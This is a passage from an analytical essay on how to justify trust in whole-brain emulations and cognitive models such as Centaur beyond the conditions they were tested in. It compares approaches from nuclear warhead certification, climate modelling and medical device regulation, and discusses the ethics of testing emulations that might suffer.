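Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and much of the criticism concerns that ambition. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) argues that Centaur leads away from such a theory, towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's creators treat its success in reproducing behaviour as a sign that its mechanisms resemble human ones. Block's machine supports both criticisms. Pirolli notes that the 2024 preprint made a stronger claim, which Centaur's creators toned down for publication. The *Nature* version describes a first step towards a theory as a model that predicts behaviour across many domains.

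Other critics suspect that Centaur relies on shortcuts. Someone who has pressed the left button nine times in a row will probably press it again, for example, and a model can predict that without understanding the task. Two 2025 studies, each covering only four experiments, found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they removed the task instructions or reduced the record to the person's past choices. A result in the original paper partly addresses this concern. In a study of economic games, Centaur predicted human players' choices with 64% accuracy, but had only 35% accuracy for an artificial player with matched statistics, so it had apparently learned something specific to people.

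Oh and Gobet (2026), who were not part of the Centaur team, gave a fuller answer in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained 14 smaller models on the same data and removed different kinds of information from the records of 27 experiments. When they replaced the details of what people saw and the feedback they received with placeholders, the models lost 75.7% of what they had gained from training, so the models must use those details. Part of that loss probably came from the unfamiliar placeholders disrupting the models' predictions, because accuracy fell below chance, and missing information alone should only reduce it to chance.

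Eight closely comparable models scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on familiar experiments, but between 0.788 and 1.033 on 18 experiments outside the training data. The best of the eight typically gave people's actual choices about 3% more probability than the worst did on the familiar experiments, and about 28% more on the new ones. A model's fit to familiar experiments would have given almost no information about how well it would extrapolate.

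All 14 models beat the best untrained language model in the study on familiar experiments, but only three did so on new ones. The comparison disadvantages the smallest models, since the untrained one was as large as the largest of the 14. Even so, it suggests that training on human choices helps much less outside the experiments that supplied those choices. Oh and Gobet conclude that such models can estimate how predictable people are in familiar kinds of experiment, and that nobody has validated them for anything else. Peng and colleagues' digital twins did worse when built on Centaur than when built on a general-purpose model, though this may be partly because of how the researchers presented the questions.

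### Asking the emulation

An emulated person could also tell us whether anything was wrong, which an emulated fly or worm could not. It would be a mistake to ignore this evidence. If an emulation said that music now sounded flat or that it could not picture its mother's face, its builders would know which abilities to check.

A report that all is well is much weaker evidence. The emulated woman has to compare how she is now with her memory of how she was to notice that she has changed, and the same faulty copying might have altered both. Some people who are paralysed on one side after a stroke sincerely deny it, because the stroke has also damaged their ability to detect the paralysis. Similarly, an emulation might have lost every memory of a friendship and so not notice that anything is missing.

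Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of faithful emulations and 90% of faulty ones would say that they feel like themselves. This report would raise the odds that an emulation is faithful by only about 6%. A complaint would double the odds that it is faulty, because 10% of faulty emulations would complain, compared with 5% of faithful ones. Complaints are likely to be stronger evidence than reassurance whenever emulations can't detect many of their own faults. A language model trained on the woman's letters would also produce the claim that it felt like itself, because that is what she would have written.

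Testimony is more useful when someone can check it. If the emulation correctly describes where the woman hid a letter, and no record mentions the place, it almost certainly contains a trace of that memory. A few dozen such successes would be excellent evidence that the scan captured her long-term memories. They would not show how she would respond to a new drug, or whether her memory would still work after fifty more years of learning.

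Complaints can also mislead. A woman who wakes to find that she is software, and that her family has buried her body, has reason to feel unlike herself even if the scan was accurate. Testers might try to separate the effects of this discovery from those of a faulty scan by giving her a convincing simulated body in a familiar room and not telling her what had happened. That would remove much of the confusion, but it would require deceiving her about whether she had died.

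### Who undergoes the tests

An emulation good enough to be worth testing as a person may also be able to suffer like one, and a bad emulation may suffer more. Linssen and Koene warn that low-quality emulations could develop mental disorders, including kinds that do not exist in nature. They also note that people disagree about which capacities would give an emulation moral status, so testers would have no agreed standard for deciding whether a particular run needed protection.

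In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposes that researchers assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would get at least the protection that a laboratory mouse gets, even if nobody knew whether it felt anything. He also suggests virtual painkillers, which could block pain without the side effects of real drugs. These would help in many experiments, but not in one that tests whether the emulation responds to pain as the original would, because they would remove the pain being studied.

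The same conflict affects most tests outside the observed range. Ordinary conversation is harmless but reveals little about how the emulation behaves outside that range. Bereavement, seizures and long isolation would reveal more, but the emulation would have to experience them. Although the original woman could agree to such tests before her scan, the emulation might reasonably change her mind.

Testers would also need many runs, because a noisy brain can respond differently each time. If the original would have accepted a certain offer half the time, testers would need roughly 800 runs from the same saved state, by the usual statistical standards, to detect an emulation that accepts it 55% of the time. Each run would be a person with a slightly different experience, whom the operators would then have to keep running, pause indefinitely or delete.

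Yudkowsky wants an AI to certify small pieces of the brain instead of testing whole ones, partly because whole-brain tests might do harm even if each simulated brain ran for only ten seconds. He calls this harm "mindcrime" in the Arbital article on faithful simulation. If the AI certified small pieces, it would not have to simulate a whole brain, or even think about one in detail, before it ran the finished upload.

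Tests on pieces as small as two cortical columns may miss a shared bias, and they cannot cover anything that only a whole person does, such as grieving. Builders could go somewhat further by testing complete systems that seem unlikely to feel anything by themselves, such as the retina or the circuits for spinal reflexes. They could subject these to heat, drugs and damage as often as they liked. To test anything larger, they would have to guess how much of a brain they could run before it became capable of suffering. If they were cautious about this, an emulated person's response to grief would go untested until someone she loved died.

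## How other fields justify models beyond their tests

People already rely on models in conditions that they can't test, or would rather not. For example, they want to know whether a model of a nuclear reactor leak is any good before a leak happens. Warhead designers, climate scientists and medical device makers have all had to decide what could justify confidence in such a model, and philosophers have argued about whether anything can.

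### Truth and fitness for purpose

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can verify or validate a computer model of a natural system. They used both words more strictly than engineers do, to mean showing that the model is true or at least represents reality correctly. A mathematical proof can establish truth because its premises contain everything relevant, but natural systems are open, so a model may always omit something relevant. Their example was a woman who says she will stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but she goes out because her mother has died, a possibility her honest statement left out.

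Matching the data doesn't solve this problem, because different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel. Some hydrologists fit a groundwater model to half their data and test it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues point out that the model usually fits the second half poorly, so the modellers adjust it again, which turns the test into further calibration. Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five studies that checked old forecasts against what had happened. None of the models had predicted accurately, typically because the modellers had misunderstood the system or hadn't expected conditions to change as they did.

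Oreskes and colleagues accept that successful predictions give a model partial support, especially if the tests are numerous and varied. They think modellers should also test in circumstances unlike those they expect to meet. This is good advice for testing emulations, since an unusual test may reveal a fault that would not show up for years in ordinary life.

In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) agrees that a good record guarantees nothing, but she thinks truth is the wrong standard. Modellers usually know from the start that their models are false in some respects. If they treat a successful test as support for a model in general, they may trust the model on questions unrelated to the test. She would ask whether a model is adequate for a purpose, meaning that a given kind of user, with a given method and in given circumstances, would very probably achieve a stated goal with it.

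Evidence that a model is adequate can come from its construction, the performance of its components, direct tests in a sample of its intended uses, and indirect tests in other situations. Construction alone can rule a model out. For example, a climate model whose ocean has no currents can't predict how currents will change. Indirect tests need more careful interpretation. A model's success at predicting how smoke spreads over flat ground is only weak evidence that it will work for a reactor surrounded by hills.

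*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some recent models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other quantities.

Parker's view works well if the purpose is narrow enough that testers can sample the situations it covers. They can check a wind-power forecast on a few hundred days and expect next month to be similar. They can't draw a fair sample of the situations that an emulated woman will meet over the next century, so the objections that Oreskes and colleagues raised matter much more for an emulation meant to live a life than for one with a single, well-defined job.

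The purpose may also be unknown when researchers collect the data. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) uses a case from microbiome research to argue that fitness for purpose can be a poor standard when different people produce and use the data. A brain scan could be an extreme case, since the people who run the emulation might be born after those who scanned the brain have died.

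### The extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel describes a related problem that he calls the extrapolator's circle. Researchers who use rats to find out whether a chemical harms people need to know that rats and people respond to it alike. But if they knew how people respond, they wouldn't need the rats. Khosrowi argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that some recent methods in economics have this problem. They are meant to apply a result from one population to another, but they need so much information about the second population that economists could work out the effect from that information alone.

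Steel's solution is to learn the mechanism in the model and then compare only the stages where the model and target are likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a poison from mould on nuts and grain, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice, which have an enzyme that quickly detoxifies it. Researchers can measure how well human liver tissue detoxifies aflatoxin without waiting to see whether people develop cancer. Human liver tissue does this poorly, so rats are a better model for humans than mice are.

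An emulation's builders could do the same for some drugs. Such a drug travels from the bloodstream to a receptor, which alters a current and then the neuron's firing. These steps are fairly few, and experimenters can check most of them in tissue. The builders couldn't do this for the woman's response to an offer of copies, because nobody can list the stages between hearing the offer and accepting it.

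### Nuclear warheads and the ratio of margin to uncertainty

The United States has conducted 1,030 nuclear tests, according to TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, but none since September 1992. Officials still certify the warheads every year. Military Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026) reports that the admiral nominated to command US nuclear forces endorsed the latest certification, even though the president had ordered new tests.

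Since 2001, the weapons laboratories have used a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties to organise much of their evidence. Congress asked for an independent review, published as the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009). The method treats an explosion as a series of steps, each of which works only if some quantity exceeds a threshold. The margin M is the distance between the threshold and the lowest value that designers expect in normal operation. The uncertainty U combines the possible errors in both numbers.

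The National Academies, of which the Council is part, give the example of a detonator that needs 100 volts, with an uncertainty of 5 volts. The firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin is therefore 50 volts and the uncertainty is 15, so

M/U = 50/15 ≈ 3.3

A ratio well above 1 is grounds for confidence. If it is close to 1, the designers need to look harder at that step.

Engineers can test many detonators, but they can't test a complete warhead, so most of its margins come from simulations. Past explosions rarely took place near a threshold, so the thresholds are uncertain too. The simulations also contain four adjustable numbers, which weapons scientists call knobs, in place of physics they don't understand in detail. They set the knobs to match old tests. The knobs are tuning parameters in O'Hagan's sense and might need different values for a different weapon.

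The reviewers called the method "sound and valuable", but the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of the review, lists serious gaps. The laboratories had not identified every step that needs a margin, and their simulations lacked some physics. A senior manager at one laboratory told the National Academies that measuring uncertainty was still a goal rather than a reality. The reviewers also found no clear way to estimate a simulation's error for an experiment nobody has done, or to measure how close a new problem is to past ones. Designers have to use their judgement, which depends on experience that fewer of them will have as time passes.

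The lack of a measure of closeness also matters for new designs. The National Research Council concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if it was close enough to designs they had tested, and told them to look for ways to quantify "close enough". Judging whether an emulation is still near its observed range requires a similar measure.

The review also explains why redundancy doesn't protect against a shared fault. Suppose 10% of a type of device fail because of random manufacturing faults. Using two devices raises the chance that at least one works from 90% to 99%. But if the devices are all the same and engineers are 90% confident that they all work, a second device adds nothing, because both will work or both will fail. Similarly, a hundred copies of one emulation could outvote one that made a random error, but if the scan or the learning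 rule was wrong, they would all share the fault and might agree on the wrong answer.

Warheads also change as they age, because radioactive decay damages their plutonium. *Plutonium Aging* (2026), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, explains that tests before 2010 found no deterioration that mattered to performance. Later tests found some effects, both in plutonium as old as the stockpile and in artificially aged samples. JASON considers the changes gradual and no reason to doubt the weapons' present performance, and expects new estimates of the margins by the 2030 fiscal year. Operators could also age an emulation artificially, by running a copy decades ahead at high speed. This would reveal some kinds of breakdown early, but there would be no equally old original to compare the copy with, and the copy might have to live through those decades.

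### Climate models

Climate models start from laws that physicists established without studying the climate, such as the conservation of energy and the way gases absorb radiation. The same laws hold in a warmer world. This is the argument from correct parts, but it is weaker for clouds, which are much smaller than the grid squares of a typical global model. Modellers therefore represent clouds with approximate formulas tuned to observations. These formulas are a major source of model discrepancy, and they may not stay accurate as the planet warms.

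Past climates can test climate models far outside the range of modern weather records. About 20,000 years ago, ice sheets covered much of North America and the air held roughly a third less carbon dioxide than it did before industrialisation. In 2021, Jiang Zhu and colleagues ran a leading American model under these conditions. The simulated world cooled by more than 11°C, while evidence from sediments and ice suggests closer to 6°C. They traced the excess cooling to the model's clouds and concluded that its forecasts of future warming were probably too high. Satellite-era observations alone had not ruled the model out.

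Modellers also run ensembles. They start one model from slightly different states to see how much chaos matters, vary its uncertain parameters, and compare models from different institutions. A wide spread in the results is a useful warning, but a narrow one is less reassuring than it looks because the institutions' models share many formulas and some code.

The best evidence for climate models comes from forecasts old enough to check. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with observed temperatures through the end of 2017, according to NASA. *Climate simulations are mostly accurate, study finds* (Marshall Independent, 2019) reports that ten of the projections were close to the observed temperatures.

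A forecast can miss because the model is wrong, or because its makers misjudged how much greenhouse gas people would emit. To separate these errors, Hausfather and his co-authors also compared the warming per unit of forcing, which is the extra heating that gases and other influences cause. Suppose a model predicted 1°C of warming from an extra 2 watts per square metre. If the real figures were 0.8°C and 1.6 watts, the forecast was too high, but the model had the right ratio of 0.5°C for each watt per square metre. By this measure, 14 of the 17 forecasts agreed with observations.

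This is an impressive record for genuine forecasts, although one of the most accurate, from 1972, owed something to luck (RealClimate, 2019). But the world warmed by only about 1°C over the period, and the forecasts were of a single global average. The energy balance limits how much that average can vary, and many local errors cancel out in it. The groundwater forecasts that failed depended on the details of particular places. Predicting a person's decision about her brother's lies is probably more like forecasting groundwater, since it depends on details that no law determines and that don't average out.

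Testers of an emulation could still borrow the correction for forcing. If they predict how a woman will behave over five years and she unexpectedly divorces, they can rerun the emulation with the events that actually happened. Its error would then reflect how it responds to those events, not how well anyone predicted them.

### Medical models and risk

Under medical rules, a model needs more evidence when more depends on it. The main standard is V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends a risk-based approach that draws on V&V 40. In a commentary on the document's draft, Lenz (2022) quotes the agency's complaint that manufacturers "often lack a clear rationale" for trusting a model in its context of use.

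The modeller first states the context of use, which is the question and the model's role in answering it. The next step is to assess risk, which combines influence and consequence. Influence is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do. Assessors usually rate each as low, medium or high and combine the ratings by judgement, although people often describe risk as influence times consequence. The risk determines how demanding the tests must be.

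In 2019, Tina Morrison and colleagues demonstrated the scheme with a pump that moves blood by spinning it. Spinning can tear red blood cells, and the contents of torn cells can harm the kidneys. In a simplified version of their example, the question is whether the pump damages too much blood, and a simulation of the flow predicts the damage at untested speeds. If engineers have also pumped real blood through the pump at several speeds, the model's influence is medium. If surgeons use the pump for a few hours in an operation, the consequence of an error is perhaps medium too. But if the same pump has to support a failing heart for weeks, an error could kill the patient. Although the equations are the same, the second use needs more evidence, such as tests closer to the limits of the pump's range.

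MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* says that the 2023 guidance covers models based on physics or mechanisms and excludes standalone machine learning. The guidance might therefore cover an emulation built from neurons and synapses, but not one of Mitelut's emulators, trained only to predict recordings. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for AI models used in decisions about drugs, which also bases risk on the model's influence and the decision's consequences.

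The ratings below are illustrative, but they show how much the same model's risk can vary with its use.

| Use | Influence | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump for a few hours of surgery | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Pump for weeks of heart support | Medium | High | High |
| Emulation that chooses which compounds to test first | Low | Low | Low |
| Emulation that replaces the first trial in people | High | High | High |
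| Emulated adviser whose every decision somebody reviews | Low | High | Medium |
| Emulated adviser left in charge for years | High | High | High |

### Screening a drug

Suppose a company has 200 compounds and wants to know which ones might cause seizures. It runs an emulation with each compound and sends the safest-looking ones to the laboratory first. If the emulation wrongly suggests that a compound is safe, tests on tissue and animals will probably reveal the mistake. If it wrongly predicts seizures, the company may lose a good drug, but nobody gets hurt.

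Modest evidence would be enough for this use. Experts would check that the emulation contains the receptors and channels that the compounds might affect. They could then test it on drugs whose effects are known. If it flagged all of 30 drugs known to cause seizures, that would be encouraging, but an emulation that missed one such drug in ten would still have about a 4% chance of flagging all 30. The result would also be little evidence that the emulation would flag a compound that causes seizures by a new mechanism.

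If the company used the emulation to set the first dose for people, without animal tests, those 30 successes would no longer be nearly enough. They came in a context where other tests could correct the emulation, though they would make this step tempting. The epilepsy models from Marseille fall between these two cases, because surgery has serious consequences but surgeons can overrule the model.

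### Relying on someone's judgement for years

Suppose a hospital asks the emulation of a respected director to run it for ten years. It isn't even clear what the assessors should assess. If the hospital only wants good decisions, it can judge the emulation by its results, like any new director, and it hardly matters whether the original would have done the same. Fidelity matters when there are no results yet, for example in an epidemic unlike any before, and the only reason to trust the emulation is that people trusted the director.

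Someone would probably review every decision at first, which would keep the emulation's influence low. But reviewers get bored, and they defer to someone who is usually right. After a few years they might approve everything without reading it. The emulation's influence would then have risen from low to high, and its risk from medium to high, without anyone changing the model or deciding to trust it more.

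A sensible rule would be to approve the emulation for particular kinds of decision and a fixed period, then widen its authority in stages. Each stage would reveal faults that show up in ordinary work but, like conversations with friends and family, could miss rare ones. The epidemic might also arrive before anyone had planned a stage for it. The assessors could test the emulation in a simulated epidemic, but they would have to compare its conduct with their own guesses about what the original would have done.

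### Which supports carry over to brains

The physics of the parts carries over best to emulations, since ion channels obey the same laws in a fever as on an ordinary day. Climate modellers agree on the equations for moving air even when they disagree about clouds. But neuroscientists, who have good equations for the nerve impulse, have no comparable agreement on how a synapse changes over years of experience, which a long-running emulation would need most.

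Ensembles can also be used with emulations. Several teams could build emulations from one scan, each choosing its own simplifications, and test them all under the same new condition. If the results disagreed, the teams would know not to rely on any of the emulations under that condition. This would take few resources for pieces of brain, but with emulations of whole people, each member of the ensemble might be someone who could suffer.

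Emulation has almost no comparable past cases. Warhead designers can learn from a thousand explosions and drug companies from many thousands of compounds, but the first emulated person would have no predecessors. Builders of the thousandth emulation could check how earlier ones had fared in bereavement or after twenty years, much as weapons laboratories might certify a warhead because it resembles tested designs. They would still have to judge how closely one person resembles another.

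Measured margins are also scarce. Doctors who give electroconvulsive therapy, a treatment for severe depression, often measure how much current it takes to cause a seizure in a particular patient. But nobody has measured how much isolation or grief a person can bear before her judgement fails, and there may be no sharp threshold. Engineers who worry about the detonator can supply 200 volts instead of 150, which doubles the ratio of margin to uncertainty to 6.7. An emulation's builders lack this remedy, because an emulated woman given more patience than the original had would be safer to rely on but no longer a faithful copy.
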